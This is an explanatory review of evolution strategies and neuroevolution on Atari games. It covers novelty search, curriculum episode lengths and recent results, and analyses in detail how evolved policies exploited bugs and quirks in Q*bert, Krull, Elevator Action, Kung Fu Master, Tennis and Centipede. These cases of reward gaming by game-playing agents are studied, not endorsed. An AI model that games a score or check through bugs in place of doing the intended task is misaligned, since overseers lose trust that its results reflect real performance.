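A local optimum is a set of parameters that scores better than anything close to it, though much better ones exist further away. An evolution strategy searches only near its current parameters, so it can stay at a local optimum for a long time.

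In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that has to surface periodically for air. Chrabaszcz and colleagues evolved networks to play it, and most of them dived to the bottom and fired left and right, sometimes hitting an enemy. They did not react when the oxygen ran low, so they soon died. Surfacing takes time that the submarine could spend shooting, and it raises the score only if the submarine gets all the way up, refills and returns to the fight. A candidate that rises halfway earns fewer points than one that stays down, so it ranks lower and the update does not favour rising.

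In Enduro, a racing game, the networks learned to accelerate and keep to the middle of the road, though they occasionally ran into the car in front and bounced back. After full training, the six runs averaged between 58 and 115 points, compared with 729 for DQN in the table above. Both habits are easy to find and score far better than random play, and Chrabaszcz and colleagues thought this was why the search had trouble leaving them.

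Neither of these is reward exploitation, because the networks' low scores accurately reflect their poor play.

### Novelty search

Conti, Madhavan and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried to get ES out of local optima by rewarding new behaviour. Their method, novelty search, needs a numerical description b of what a network did during an episode. For Atari they used the contents of the console's 128 bytes of memory at every time step. An archive stores the descriptions of earlier networks. The novelty of a new network is its average distance from the k most similar entries in the archive:

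N(θ) = (1/k) Σⱼ |b(θ) − bⱼ|

The simplest version replaces the game score with novelty and otherwise follows the OpenAI ES update, g = (1/(σλ)) Σ N(θ + σεᵢ) εᵢ. Suppose the archive is full of episodes in which the submarine sat on the seabed until it ran out of oxygen. Another such episode produces nearly the same sequence of memory states, so its novelty is low. An episode in which the submarine surfaces produces a different sequence, so the update moves the network towards surfacing even if that episode scored fewer points. The method also keeps several networks and chooses which one to update at random, favouring those with higher novelty.

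Ignoring the score throws away useful information, so Conti and colleagues tested two combinations. One ranks the candidates by score and by novelty, then averages the two ranks. The other weights the score by w and novelty by 1 − w. It starts with w = 1, which is ordinary ES, lowers w when the score stops improving, and raises it again when progress resumes.

The experiments covered all four methods on 12 games, with five runs each and about two billion frames per run. The table gives median scores for five games, with published DQN scores at 200 million frames for comparison.

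| Game | ES | Novelty only | Equal weights | Adaptive weights | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 3,284 | 1,125 | 2,186 | 4,846 | 2,404 |
| Beam Rider | 872 | 806 | 877 | 906 | 10,564 |
| Frostbite | 367 | 250 | 2,979 | 3,785 | 1,000 |
| Seaquest | 960 | 1,045 | 2,330 | 960 | 4,163 |
| Zaxxon | 9,885 | 1,762 | 6,723 | 7,303 | 4,806 |

In Seaquest, ordinary ES settled early into never surfacing. With novelty alone, the submarine learned to come up for air in all five runs, though it shot poorly. Weighting novelty and reward equally more than doubled the ES score. Adaptive weighting made no difference at first, because the weight w changed by only 0.05 every 50 iterations and training lasted 200 iterations. When Conti and colleagues let w change every 10 iterations, the adaptive version did as well as equal weighting.

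Conti and colleagues had noticed ES getting stuck in five of the 12 games, and equal weights raised the median score in all five. The gain ranged from eightfold in Frostbite to less than 1% in Beam Rider. In games where ES was not stuck, equal weights usually lowered the score, as in Alien and Zaxxon. Adaptive weights beat ordinary ES in eight of the 12 games, so they are the safer choice.

The networks saw only the screen, but the method calculated novelty from the game's internal memory, which an ordinary Atari player cannot access. This memory records such things as the positions of the player and the enemies. Because the novelty distance adds up over all time steps, long episodes tend to count as more novel than short ones. In Seaquest, this may have rewarded staying alive as much as behaving differently.

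Gradient-based methods can also get stuck in this way. Such and colleagues built a maze in which a robot earns more reward as its straight-line distance to the goal shrinks, so dead ends near the goal become traps. The genetic algorithm, ES, DQN and A2C all failed to reach the goal when trained on this reward, but the genetic algorithm succeeded when trained on novelty instead.

### Progressive episode lengths

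In 2019, Fuks and colleagues tried a different remedy by training on short games first. They observed that even high-scoring ES networks can be clumsy. A network might do well at Pong overall but still fail to return easy balls reliably. Short games help the networks learn basic skills, and because these games finish sooner, the search can test more candidates in the same time.

The first stage limits episodes to half the average length of a game played at random. Random games average about 150 steps in Breakout and 3,200 in Enduro. The limit then doubles at each stage, and each stage starts from the previous stage's network. Fuks and colleagues tested two timetables, one with hour-long stages and one that starts with a 20-minute stage and doubles the time at each stage. Within a stage, the algorithm is canonical ES with nearly the same settings as in 2018. Fuks and colleagues also give the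 step size, σ = 0.01, which the 2018 paper left out.

Both timetables mainly sped up early learning when compared with ordinary canonical ES on nine games, with five runs each. After two hours, the average improvement was 49% with one-hour stages and 80% with doubling stages. After ten hours, it had shrunk to 28% and 32%, although each timetable was then ahead in seven of the nine games.

The 80% average gain depends heavily on two games. In Bank Heist, the mean score rose from 41.6 to 229.8. In Pong, it tripled from 4.8 to 14.4, but this ratio means little because a Pong score is the difference between the two players' points and can be negative. Without these two games, the average gain is about 42%.

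The Enduro score was 88.0 after two hours, compared with 55.6 for ordinary ES, and 108.6 after ten hours, compared with 78.6, still far below DQN. Seaquest scores were worse than ordinary ES after two hours, at 797 with doubling stages compared with 1,263. After ten hours, one timetable was slightly ahead of ordinary ES and the other slightly behind. A likely reason for the early drop is that a short episode can end before the oxygen runs out, so staying at the bottom is not penalised. A side experiment with three runs per setting fits this explanation. Starting at an eighth of the random-play length instead of half cut the mean Seaquest score from 1,161 to 526, but raised the Pong score from 14 to 21.

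Scores on Space Invaders were also lower, with a ten-hour mean of 1,448 or 1,611 compared with 2,031 for ordinary ES. The mothership, which is worth many points, appears only after a while, and the networks had not encountered it in their first two hours of training. The time limit therefore affects which strategies the search finds, as do the scoring rules.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

O'Connor, Nash and colleagues (2025), in *Playing Atari Space Invaders with Sparse Cosine Optimized Policy Evolution*, used CMA-ES to reach scores similar to those of the large 2018 runs with a small fraction of the computation. They compressed the screen to make the problem small enough for the full algorithm. They used the discrete cosine transform to describe each frame as a sum of wave patterns, kept the 125 × 125 coarsest patterns, and set the weakest of these to zero. Two small weight matrices then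 turned the result into a value for each of the six actions. The policy has only 875 parameters, so the covariance matrix of CMA-ES has about 383,000 distinct entries.

The best of 50 runs scored 4,065, and the average was 1,993.5. O'Connor and colleagues compare this with the 678.5 that Salimans and colleagues reported for OpenAI ES, and describe their result as the state of the art for gradient-free methods. But the three OpenAI ES runs that Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained for longer averaged about 1,974 in the same game, so the two methods are roughly level. CMA-ES has a clearer advantage in computation, since a run takes a day and a half on one processor core, while each of those OpenAI ES runs used 4,000 CPU-hours. The CMA-ES figure excludes the preliminary runs needed to choose the compression settings.

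These policies trained on a game with no randomness. O'Connor and colleagues then tested them with sticky actions, where the emulator has a 25% chance of repeating the previous action instead of the one chosen. The average score fell from 1,993.5 to 464.6. They call the decline limited, which is hard to accept for a loss of 77%. Another configuration, which zeroes more of the patterns, held up better, falling from 2,084.5 to 1,006.1.

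*Evolution Strategies for Deep RL pretraining* (Martínez, Gupta and colleagues, April 2026) compared a basic form of OpenAI ES with gradient-based methods on tasks of increasing difficulty. In Flappy Bird, where the player steers a bird through gaps between pipes, ES quickly found a stable policy. DQN eventually scored higher, but needed more training, and its performance sometimes collapsed without recovering. In Breakout, DQN reached about 30 points. ES levelled off at about 1.5 when it played from the screen and about 4 when it used a much smaller network that received the console's memory instead.

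Breakout scores depend heavily on the scale of training. Salimans and colleagues list a DQN score of 303.9, ten times higher, and the best canonical ES run in 2018 averaged 105.7. The 2026 comparison is therefore evidence about modest training budgets, where ES seems to do particularly badly on games it has to learn from pixels.

Martínez and colleagues also tested simulated walking robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, using PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) as the gradient-based method. PPO learned up to 20 times faster than ES on one robot but failed to settle on a good policy for two others. ES was slow but gave similar results each time, and it fully solved all but one of the tasks. A short period of ES training gave gradient-based methods a better starting point in Flappy Bird, as Martínez and colleagues had hoped, but made little or no difference in Breakout or on the robots.

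ES looks stronger when the task keeps changing. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (October 2026), Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues trained networks on sequences of 20 tasks or on two alternating tasks, without telling them when the task changed. The tasks included balancing a pole, navigating simple rooms and solving physics puzzles from pixels, but no Atari games. They rated each method by its score on each task just after training on it, minus how much that score had dropped by the end of the run. ES had the best rating in 8 of 18 settings, by a statistically significant margin over every gradient-based method. No gradient-based method had an equivalent lead in any setting, and the remaining settings had no clear winner between evolutionary and gradient-based methods. The genetic algorithm learned new tasks best in ten settings but always forgot more than ES.

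Nisioti and colleagues attribute this to ES raising the average score of a cloud of perturbed networks. It therefore tends to end up in regions where the weights can change a good deal without spoiling the play, and a wide region is more likely to overlap with one that solves the next task. When they tested this by adding noise to trained networks, the ES networks tolerated the most. There were exceptions. When the experimenters reversed the controls in two of the tasks, all the ES candidates scored about the same, so ranking them gave ES no useful information, and it learned only one version of the controls. On a running-robot task, gradient-based methods scored higher even when the task never changed.

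*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* introduces EGGROLL, a faster form of ES that builds its noise from smaller matrices. For a 1,000 × 1,000 weight matrix, it can store as few as 2,000 random numbers instead of a million. Billion-parameter models train about a hundred times faster than with ordinary ES, with populations of over a million candidates. On tasks learned from scratch, including games such as 2048 and Snake, EGGROLL performed about as well as ordinary ES.

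### Against the best gradient-based players

Evolution strategies (ES) are roughly competitive with the original DQN if they can use many more frames. Ordinary ES with two billion frames beat DQN with 200 million frames in five of the 12 games that Conti and colleagues tested. The main practical advantage of ES is speed, because it can train on hundreds of processors in an hour or two, while DQN took a week or more.

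The best gradient-based players are far ahead of DQN. O'Connor and colleagues single out Agent57, a 2020 system that beat the human benchmark in all 57 games of the usual Atari set, and MuZero, which learns a model of the game and uses it to plan ahead. None of the black-box results above comes close to that breadth. O'Connor and colleagues report that the record-setting systems trained on hundreds of millions to billions of frames, a range that includes the one or two billion ES typically used, so a shortage of frames alone doesn't explain the gap in score. In Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are very rare, all four methods that Conti and colleagues tested, with and without novelty, had a median score of zero.

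## The two Q\*bert exploits

Canonical ES found two ways to collect points in Q\*bert that the game's designers did not intend. Chrabaszcz and colleagues described both in a February 2018 preprint. Their conference version, published later that year, explains the first exploit differently and adds evidence about the second.

### The game and its points

Q\*bert, a small orange creature, hops diagonally between the cubes of the pyramid. In the first round, he only has to land on a cube once to turn it the target colour. He loses a life if he hops off the edge, unless he lands on one of the floating discs beside the pyramid, which carry him back to the top. The most dangerous enemy is Coily, a purple snake that follows Q\*bert around the pyramid. If Coily is close behind when Q\*bert escapes on a disc, it jumps after him and falls to its death.

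According to the instruction manual for the Atari 2600 version, Parker Brothers' *Q\*bert* (1988), changing a cube earns 25 points, catching the green ball 100, catching a creature called Sam 300, luring Coily off the pyramid 500, and completing a round 3,100. The Atari pyramid has six rows, according to Arcade History's *Q\*bert (Model PB5360)*, and therefore 21 cubes. Changing all of them in the first round earns 525 points, only 25 more than luring Coily off the pyramid once. With the bonus, finishing the round earns at least 3,625.

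### Jumping off with the enemy

In the first exploit, the policy changes some cubes at the start of the game and then stops. It waits until Coily is on an adjacent cube and hops off the edge where there is no disc. Coily follows and dies, and the game awards the points for killing it. Q\*bert then reappears on the pyramid, another Coily arrives, and the policy repeats the maneuver.

Q\*bert should run out of lives after a few of these jumps. In the preprint, Chrabaszcz and colleagues wrote that Q\*bert does lose a life with each jump, but earns enough points for a new one by killing Coily. In the conference version, they wrote instead that the game doesn't count the jump as a lost life, for reasons they do not know, and that this "turned out to be a known bug".

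The manual supports the later explanation. It lists one extra Q\*bert after the first five rounds and another for every four rounds after that, and it mentions no extra lives for points. A policy that never finishes round one would therefore never earn a life back. The mistake could have arisen because, on a recording, the number of lives stays the same after each jump.

The correction also means that the exploit relies on a bug, since the game doesn't count the death. Trading a life for enough points to earn another would have been a dull strategy within the rules, like standing still in Kung Fu Master.

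Players already knew about a very similar fault. Atari Compendium, a catalogue of Atari games and their bugs, credits Tom E. Swingle with discovering that Q\*bert can jump off the top cube to the right, with Coily close behind, without losing a life. A patient player can pass 100,000 points this way without leaving the first pyramid. The Compendium lists the evolved policy's version separately because that jump goes off to the left from the left-hand cube in the second row. The policy may therefore have found a new place where the trick works.

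Chrabaszcz and colleagues give no separate score for this exploit. In principle, the loop can continue indefinitely, but apart from the run with the second exploit, no Q\*bert run in their main results averaged more than 16,673 points, equivalent to killing Coily about 33 times. Either the looping policy came from one of their preliminary runs or it did not keep up the loop for long.

### The round that does not end

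The second exploit produced the scores of nearly a million. It begins with the policy completing the first pyramid, though its play looks clumsy. One viewer of the recording, in a forum thread started by LS650 (2018), noted that Q\*bert jumped off the bottom row three times in quick succession and finished the pyramid on the last life.

The cubes then start to blink and the first pyramid stays on the screen, whereas the game would normally award the bonus and draw a new pyramid with a new target colour. Q\*bert can still move, and no enemies threaten him. The policy makes him hop around, seemingly at random, while the score climbs rapidly until the episode reaches its frame cap.

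The preprint calls this an in-game bug, but the first Atari players to see the recording doubted this. Some suspected the emulator, which was reasonable because the ALE used an old version of Stella. In another AtariAge forum thread, mckafka99's *Qbert infinite points* (2018), a player tried moving after the end of the level and could not reproduce the effect.

By the end of March a player called gsampson35 had reproduced the glitch on a real console, which shows that the fault is in the game and not the emulator. The player followed the policy's moves through the first round, paused for a split second when the round ended, and then started hopping. According to gsampson35, Q\*bert could move only within the bottom two rows. The conference version cites a reproduction on the original console, and Kotaku Australia reports that players have also repeated the glitch in tool-assisted speedruns,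 where software helps them time each input precisely.

The Compendium adds some detail about what happens next:

- Without the slight pause before the first hop, a red Coily appears, the blinking stops and the next round begins as usual.
- Q\*bert can climb above the bottom rows by hopping when the cube underfoot is blue.
- If Q\*bert reaches the top, a black Coily and garbled graphics appear and the round resets.
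- Jumping onto the remaining disc at the lower left returns the game to normal.

To get the points, a player therefore has to pause at the right moment and then avoid the exits. The policy had no information about these requirements, but its hopping only had to avoid the exits often enough for some candidates to score very highly.

The conference version calls the second bug "previously unknown". That is fair for published bugs, but two players on the forums said they had seen it before. One remembered the blinking mode appearing once on a real console but didn't know what had triggered it. The other, FujiSkunk, had run into it repeatedly while moving the joystick during the end-of-round bonus, always with Coily on the board, and had usually died before noticing any extra points. Both posted after watching or reading about the policy's play, so their memories are weak evidence. FujiSkunk's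 account is more convincing because it includes conditions that the preprint does not mention. People had probably triggered the bug by accident, but nobody appears to have documented it or used it for points before 2018.

### A possible cause in the game's code

A forum user called ChildOfCv posted the most detailed explanation in LS650's thread in July 2020. It depends on how the game arranges its 128 bytes of memory.

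The game keeps a list of the horizontal positions of objects on the pyramid, with one entry for each row below the top. The next byte, at address $D0, holds the countdown for the end-of-round bonus. The round ends when the countdown reaches zero. If an object were assigned to a row below the bottom one, the game would write its horizontal position over the countdown.

ChildOfCv thinks that Coily can end up in such a row. When Coily's own counter reaches 7, the game chooses Coily's next cube by comparing Coily's position with Q\*bert's, and when the counter reaches 0, Coily moves there. At the end of a round, the game sets the counter to 32, which freezes Coily for a while. If the game had already chosen a cube but Coily had not yet moved, the counter passes 7 a second time and the game chooses another cube one step further on, so Coily moves two rows at once. Players had already noticed these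 double moves, typically after the green ball had frozen the enemies.

When the policy completed the pyramid, Q\*bert was in the bottom row and Coily was just above him. A double move would put Coily in row seven, but the pyramid has only six rows. Coily's position would then repeatedly overwrite the countdown, so the countdown would never reach zero and the round would never end. This would also explain the points, if the game pays out the bonus while the countdown is running.

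The theory explains why Coily disappears and why FujiSkunk remembered that Coily always had to be on the board. It may also explain why the round ends when a Coily reappears, since Coily would no longer be in the row that interferes with the countdown. But the theory is unconfirmed. ChildOfCv called it "just a theory" and had not yet watched the memory during the glitch. Anyone who can run the policy should be able to check it fairly easily, because the ALE lets a program read all 128 bytes of memory after every frame. If the theory is right, the byte at $D0 should keep changing to match Coily's horizontal position.

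### How the search came upon it

Chrabaszcz and colleagues told The Register, a technology news site, how they think the search found the bug, and Alphr's *AI learns to cheat at Q\*bert* reprints their answer. The search first had to produce policies that could almost complete the first level, which it did through many small improvements. The researchers suspect that one candidate then happened to trigger the bug and scored far more than the others in its iteration. It therefore received the largest weight in the weighted mean, and the parameters moved slowly into a region where more and more candidates triggered the bug.

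The word "slowly" fits the algorithm, since even a top-ranked candidate with a million points gets only about 8% of the weight. A single lucky episode could shift the parameters a little. For the exploit to become dominant, that shift would have to make it more common among later candidates, so that those using it filled more of the top places.

Their results show that one of the three canonical ES runs began using the bug between the "1 hour" checkpoint and the end of training. At that checkpoint, the three runs averaged 8,000, 6,625 and 5,850 points, and each policy got exactly the same score in all 30 test episodes. None of the three OpenAI ES runs was using the bug by the end of training, and their best average was 12,775. Only one of the six long runs ended up exploiting it, which suggests that the discovery took a good deal of luck.

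Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not know exactly what triggers the bug. They thought it might require play that looks bad at first, such as wasting time or losing a life. If so, they argued, standard reinforcement learning would rarely find it, because learning from each small reward favours strategies that bring quick rewards. The three lost lives in the recording are consistent with this but don't show that losing lives is necessary. According to ChildOfCv's theory, the bug depends on Coily's position and the value of its counter when the last cube changes, not on the number of lives left.

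### Reading 263,242 ± 433,050

In the results table, the run that found the second bug has a mean score of 263,242 over its 30 test episodes, with a standard deviation of 433,050. A standard deviation so much larger than the mean suggests that a few scores were huge and many were small.

The preprint confirms this, as the same policy scored low in 22 of the 30 episodes. The instructions for Chrabaszcz's code, *Canonical_ES_Atari*, tell users to rerun the policy until the bug appears, and report that it appeared in 8 of 30 runs. They also link to a recording of a failed attempt.

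The two published numbers are enough to estimate the scores in both groups. Suppose that every successful episode earned h points and every failed one earned l. The mean gives one equation:

(8/30)h + (22/30)l = 263,242

For two outcomes, the standard deviation is the gap between them multiplied by the square root of the product of their frequencies:

(h − l) × √(8/30 × 22/30) = 433,050

The square root is 0.4422, so the gap h − l is about 979,270. Substituting this into the first equation gives l = 263,242 − (8/30) × 979,270, or about 2,100, and h is about 981,400.

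Another common formula for the standard deviation divides by 29 instead of 30 to correct for the small sample. With that formula, the gap is about 962,800, l is roughly 6,500 and h is roughly 969,300. Either way, the policy earned close to a million points in eight episodes and a few thousand in the other 22.

The next row of the same table, which lists another Q\*bert policy's score as 16,673.3 ± 6.2, shows which formula Chrabaszcz and colleagues used. All the awards in the manual are multiples of 25, so the 30 scores must add up to 500,200, the only multiple of 25 that gives this mean after rounding. The scores vary least if 28 episodes earned 16,675 and two earned 16,650. Dividing by 30 then gives the published deviation of 6.2, while dividing by 29 gives 6.3. Any other set of scores with the same total would give a larger deviation with either formula. Chrabaszcz and colleagues must therefore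 have divided by 30, which makes 2,100 the better estimate for a failed episode.

That estimate still assumes that all eight successes scored the same. If their scores instead had a standard deviation of 50,000, the failures would average about 2,600. Both figures are below the 3,625 points for completing a round, so the policy probably didn't finish the first pyramid in most of the failed episodes.

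The calculation also supports the count of eight successes. With nine, the same two equations would make the score of a failed episode negative, which is impossible in Q\*bert. With seven, a failed episode would earn about 24,000 points, which is not low compared with the other scores in the table.

This policy's mean score was 263,242, but no episode scored close to that. In a typical episode it did much worse than the policy in the next row, which almost always scored 16,675. Its mean is higher because of an event that happens in about a quarter of episodes.

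The top score also depends on the frame cap. The preprint describes it as close to a million "for our episode time limit", which was 25,000 steps, or about 39 points per step. Nothing in the game was about to stop the policy from collecting more, so a cap twice as long would have allowed nearly two million points. If each step lasts four frames, the five-minute cap from the original ALE experiments would have limited the same policy to less than 180,000. Reaching the glitch takes skill, but after that the score depends more on the cap than on how well the policy plays.

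### What the press got wrong

The story spread quickly, and some retellings contain errors that still circulate. Alphr wrote that the program learned to exploit the bug every time it played, but it failed to do so in almost three-quarters of the test episodes. Silicon UK's *'Evolutionary' AI Tricks Classic Video Game Q\*bert Into Delivering Points Overdrive* did report the 22 low scores.

Several accounts also gave the impression that the bug was in the arcade game. MIT Technology Review's *AI can beat us at games*, for instance, called the game "the arcade classic Q\*bert", but the policy played the 1983 Atari 2600 version, a separate program with a smaller pyramid and fewer kinds of enemy. The BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game* asked Warren Davis, who had worked on the arcade original. Davis said that the recording "certainly doesn't look right" but that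 he did not expect the arcade version to behave in the same way. He also said he was unfamiliar with the Atari version's code, so his comments don't explain what went wrong on the console. If ChildOfCv is right that the bug depends on the Atari program's memory layout, there is no reason to expect it in the arcade version.

The BBC article also said that no human player was believed to have found either trick. This is wrong for the jump with Coily and doubtful for the blinking pyramid. The article repeated the preprint's idea that each jump earned enough points for another life, which was understandable in early 2018. Kotaku Australia repeated it late that year, after the conference version had corrected it.

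The BBC reported in its headline and opening line that the program beat Q\*bert, but in the episodes that made it famous, the policy completed one pyramid and never reached the second.

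## Score loops, safe spots and other exploits of game rules

Four years before the Q\*bert result, Hausknecht and colleagues evolved players that scored points in ways the games' designers are unlikely to have planned. They found these strategies by chance among their best players while studying which kinds of neuroevolution work on Atari games and how much of the screen a network needs to see.

### The 2014 study

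The study compared four methods (conventional neuroevolution, CMA-ES, NEAT and HyperNEAT) and three kinds of input across 61 games. For the first kind, the researchers played each game, saved pictures of the objects they met and sorted them into at most eight classes, such as ghosts or cars. The network then received a coarse map of where each class of object was. The second was the screen itself, reduced to a 16 × 21 grid and eight colours, which only HyperNEAT could handle. The third was random noise, used to check whether the networks were memorising moves.

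A network's fitness was its score in a single episode of at most 50,000 frames, or nearly 14 minutes. One episode was enough because the emulator did not yet offer random starting states, so a network would play the same way every time.

The table lists the five games with the clearest exploits. For each game, it gives the average score of the method that Hausknecht and colleagues credit with the exploit, with the object maps as input. The planning scores, which they took from earlier work, come from programs that use the emulator to look ahead before every move. The human scores are records from a fan website.

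| Game | Method | Evolved players | Planning | Human record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krull | HyperNEAT | 23,890 | 5,037 | not listed |
| Elevator Action | Conventional neuroevolution | 32,460 | 18,100 | not listed |
| Gopher | HyperNEAT | 6,252 | 20,560 | not listed |
| Beam Rider | HyperNEAT | 1,443 | 6,625 | 23,020 |
| Kung Fu Master | Conventional neuroevolution | 83,080 | 48,855 | 65,130 |

According to the paper's caption, the evolved scores come from a single run. This can't be right for every column, because one of the Bowling scores is 250.4 and a single game gives a whole-number score. Elsewhere, the paper gives five trials per result for these methods. Averaging over five trials would explain why the Kung Fu Master score here is lower than the 99,800 that Hausknecht and colleagues report for their best player.

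In Gopher and Beam Rider, the evolved players scored well below the planner. Strange strategies that are easy to notice on a recording don't necessarily score well.

### Score loops

Hausknecht and colleagues found score loops in Krull, Elevator Action and Gopher, and grouped the three together. The loops have little in common except that only the frame cap kept their scores finite.

*Krull* follows the plot of a 1983 fantasy film. According to AtariProtos, a website about Atari prototypes, the hero, Colwyn, first fights the Slayers who invade his wedding, but they always carry off his bride, Lyssa, however many he kills. He then climbs a moving web, avoiding a giant spider, to reach the Widow at the top, who tells him where Lyssa is imprisoned. Next he must ride across the Iron Desert and reach the Black Fortress before sunrise, or he loses a life and has to return to the Widow. At the fortress,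 he has to free Lyssa and defeat the Beast that guards her.

The evolved player never reaches the end of this story. According to Hausknecht and colleagues' captions for their recordings, it earns an extra life by surviving the web, loses that life while crossing the desert, and returns to the web. Each cycle therefore leaves the number of lives unchanged while the points accumulate. The player probably loses the life by missing the fortress, since that is the failure that sends Colwyn back to the Widow.

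The planner would have had trouble finding this loop because a cycle in Krull spans several screens. One version could search only about a third of a second ahead, though the other looked further. Hausknecht and colleagues cite the game as an example of evolved policies benefiting from a sequence of actions longer than a planner's horizon.

The designers clearly wanted the player to rescue Lyssa. According to MobyGames, a database of video games, the game starts again at a harder level after the rescue. A skilled human would probably call the loop milking the game for points. Every step follows the rules, so it isn't strictly cheating, but it doesn't count as finishing Krull.

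Elevator Action is a more doubtful case. The player is a spy who has to collect secret documents from a 30-storey building and escape in a car at the bottom. The evolved player instead repeats a sequence of timed jumps and ducks, dodging bullets and defeating enemies. In the recording, some bullets hit it and the death animation begins, but it doesn't die. Hausknecht and colleagues wondered whether this was a bug.

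This was almost certainly a bug. Atari never released Elevator Action for the 2600, and Hidden Palace's *Elevator Action (Atari 2600 prototype)* estimates that the surviving version is about 75% complete. AtariProtos's *Elevator Action* describes its many faults. If the player keeps pushing up, the character hovers just above the enemies' bullets. Pushing up during the death animation stops the animation and makes the character jump instead. With good timing, this makes the character invincible everywhere except inside an elevator, where it can't jump.

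This matches the recording closely. A network that spends most of its time jumping would also cancel many of its own deaths without reacting to them, so the search could have found the bug just by favouring networks that jumped a lot. Most players would consider it cheating to do this on purpose in a competition. More strangely, a benchmark for general competence included an unfinished game, in which the programmer had not yet decided what happens when a bullet hits the player.

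In Gopher, the player is a farmer with a shovel who protects three carrots from a gopher. The HyperNEAT player defends its last carrot with quick reflexes and hard blows, and can keep this up until time runs out. Hausknecht and colleagues thought a human would struggle to do the same for long. The loop is endless because the game cannot overwhelm a player with perfect reactions. This is a limitation of the game's design and hardly an exploit, since protecting carrots is the object of the game.

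An unbounded score can come from skill, a generous rule or a bug. It doesn't guarantee a high total, because the total depends on how quickly the player scores points before the time limit. The Gopher loop would eventually have overtaken the planner's 20,560 points, but it averaged less than a third of that in the time allowed.

### Safe places and waiting

In Beam Rider, the player's ship moves between lanes of light and shoots at alien craft to clear one sector after another. An evolved player learned to flick the joystick left and right so quickly that the ship stayed between two lanes, where nothing could hit it. The ship has to leave this safe spot briefly to shoot back, which exposes it to attack. The paper credits HyperNEAT with this behavior, while the captions credit NEAT.

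The designers surely meant the ship to be vulnerable, and many players would call hiding between lanes a glitch. But it didn't help much. Even the NEAT players, which did better than HyperNEAT here, averaged only 1,900 points, about a twelfth of the human record. Points come from shooting, so invulnerability raises the score only by leaving more time to shoot. This barely counts as reward exploitation under the definition used at the start, because the scores were not high.

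Waiting worked much better in Kung Fu Master, where the player that stood still beat the human record by more than 50%. Conventional neuroevolution, the simplest of the four methods and one of the worst on average, produced this player. Hausknecht and colleagues expected such play from an algorithm that optimises only the final score, but they still saw it as the weakness of evolved policies.

Wilson, Luga and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving simple programs for playing Atari games*, found nearly the same strategy with a different method and explained why the strategy works. They used Cartesian genetic programming, which evolves a small program in the form of a graph. Each node applies one simple function, such as an average, a comparison or a square root, to the results of other nodes. The program receives the red, green and blue layers of the screen, calculates a number for each possible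 action, and plays the action with the highest one. In each generation, the search makes nine mutated copies of the current best program, and a copy that does at least as well replaces it. A program has only 40 nodes, many of them unused, so people can read it.

The Kung Fu Master program alternates between a crouching punch and a sideways step. In most cases, the average brightness of one colour layer alone triggers the punch. The punch is enough to defeat the enemies, and crouching avoids half the bullets. The low and high kicks would leave the fighter more exposed, so the crouching punch seems to be the best attack in the game. The strategy can score 57,800 points, in episodes only about half as long as in the 2014 study. A professional game tester scored 22,736, and the best deep-learning program in the same comparison scored 40,835.

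One of the researchers then tried crouching and punching by hand, scored better than with normal play, and now uses no other attack. It is hard to call a strategy cheating when a person can learn it from a program, use it openly and score better. The designers presumably hoped players would use the whole range of moves, but they made one move better than the rest, and the search found it.

In Tennis, all five runs by Wilson and colleagues ended with a score of exactly 0, where the human tester scored −8.9 and A3C about −6. Ordinary play is unlikely to produce five identical zeros, so the most likely explanation is that the agents never served, a behaviour Bellemare and colleagues had noticed years earlier. In real tennis, an umpire would penalise a player for refusing to serve. The designers intended agents to play, but the game counts a match that never begins as a draw.

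All five runs in Pitfall also scored 0. In this game, the player explores a jungle for treasure and loses points for accidents, and the first treasure is many screens from the start. The deep-learning programs in the comparison lost between 15 and 187 points, so 0 ranks first among the programs listed, though the human record is 109,858. The evolved player may have been cautious or motionless, but in either case it found no treasure.

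### Holding down one button

Some programs get high scores without using any information from the screen. In Centipede, the player moves around the bottom of the screen and shoots at a centipede that winds down through a field of mushrooms. A program that chooses "up, right and fire" on every frame scores 12,890 points. *Emergent Tangled Graph Representations for Atari Game Playing Agents* (Kelly and Heywood, 2017) lists scores of 8,309 for DQN and 11,963 for a professional game tester.

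Kelly and Heywood evolved teams of short programs. Each program in a team reads a few values from the screen and calculates a bid, and the team plays the joystick action of the program with the highest bid. Mutation sometimes replaces a program's action with a link to another team, whose programs then bid among themselves. A single team can grow into a "tangled program graph" that responds differently to different situations. The first teams are random, and a random team in which one program always wins the bidding repeats the same joystick action for the whole game.

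In Centipede, the constant action was an easy starting point, but evolution moved past it because a more responsive player could score higher. Kelly and Heywood's best graph averaged 34,732 points over 30 test games. It contained 28 teams, executed about 516 instructions per decision, and used 39% of the screen.

An early Centipede program by Wilson and colleagues pressed "down, left and fire" on every frame, which moved the player into the bottom left corner, which most enemies don't reach. Later programs used the screen to dodge approaching enemies, but most returned to the corner and resumed firing once the danger had passed. Training used sticky actions, which randomly repeat the previous action. These repeats would disrupt a precisely timed sequence of moves but don't affect a program that always takes the same action.

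The designers of Centipede wanted the player to aim and dodge, but the score rewards hits and survival, and a program can get both by staying in a corner. Human players look for safe corners too, so few would call this cheating. Wilson and colleagues were more troubled that players like this one and the Kung Fu puncher "do not seem as if they have learned about the game". This criticism is fair, especially for the early Centipede program, which would behave the same way in any other game.

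Repeating a single action can also be a first step toward playing a game as intended. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road and scores only on reaching the other side. A learner that starts with random moves rarely gets there, because cars keep knocking the chicken back. Hausknecht and colleagues report that all their methods quickly evolved networks that only pushed up, and that later generations refined these to avoid the cars. The best method averaged 32 crossings, compared with a human record of 34. Unlike firing from a corner, always pushing up is a crude version of the intended task, and raising the score meant getting better at that task.

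Video Pinball is harder to judge. Conventional neuroevolution reached 407,876 points against a human record of 56,851. But NEAT networks that received only noise as input averaged 426,194, compared with 253,986 for those given the objects' positions, so a huge score evidently doesn't require tracking the ball. The networks may have found a rhythm of flipper movements that works blindly. Hausknecht and colleagues suspected as much, suggesting that some games reward extensions of "simple-minded strategies". But since the games always played out identically, the networks could equally have memorised a lucky sequence of moves.

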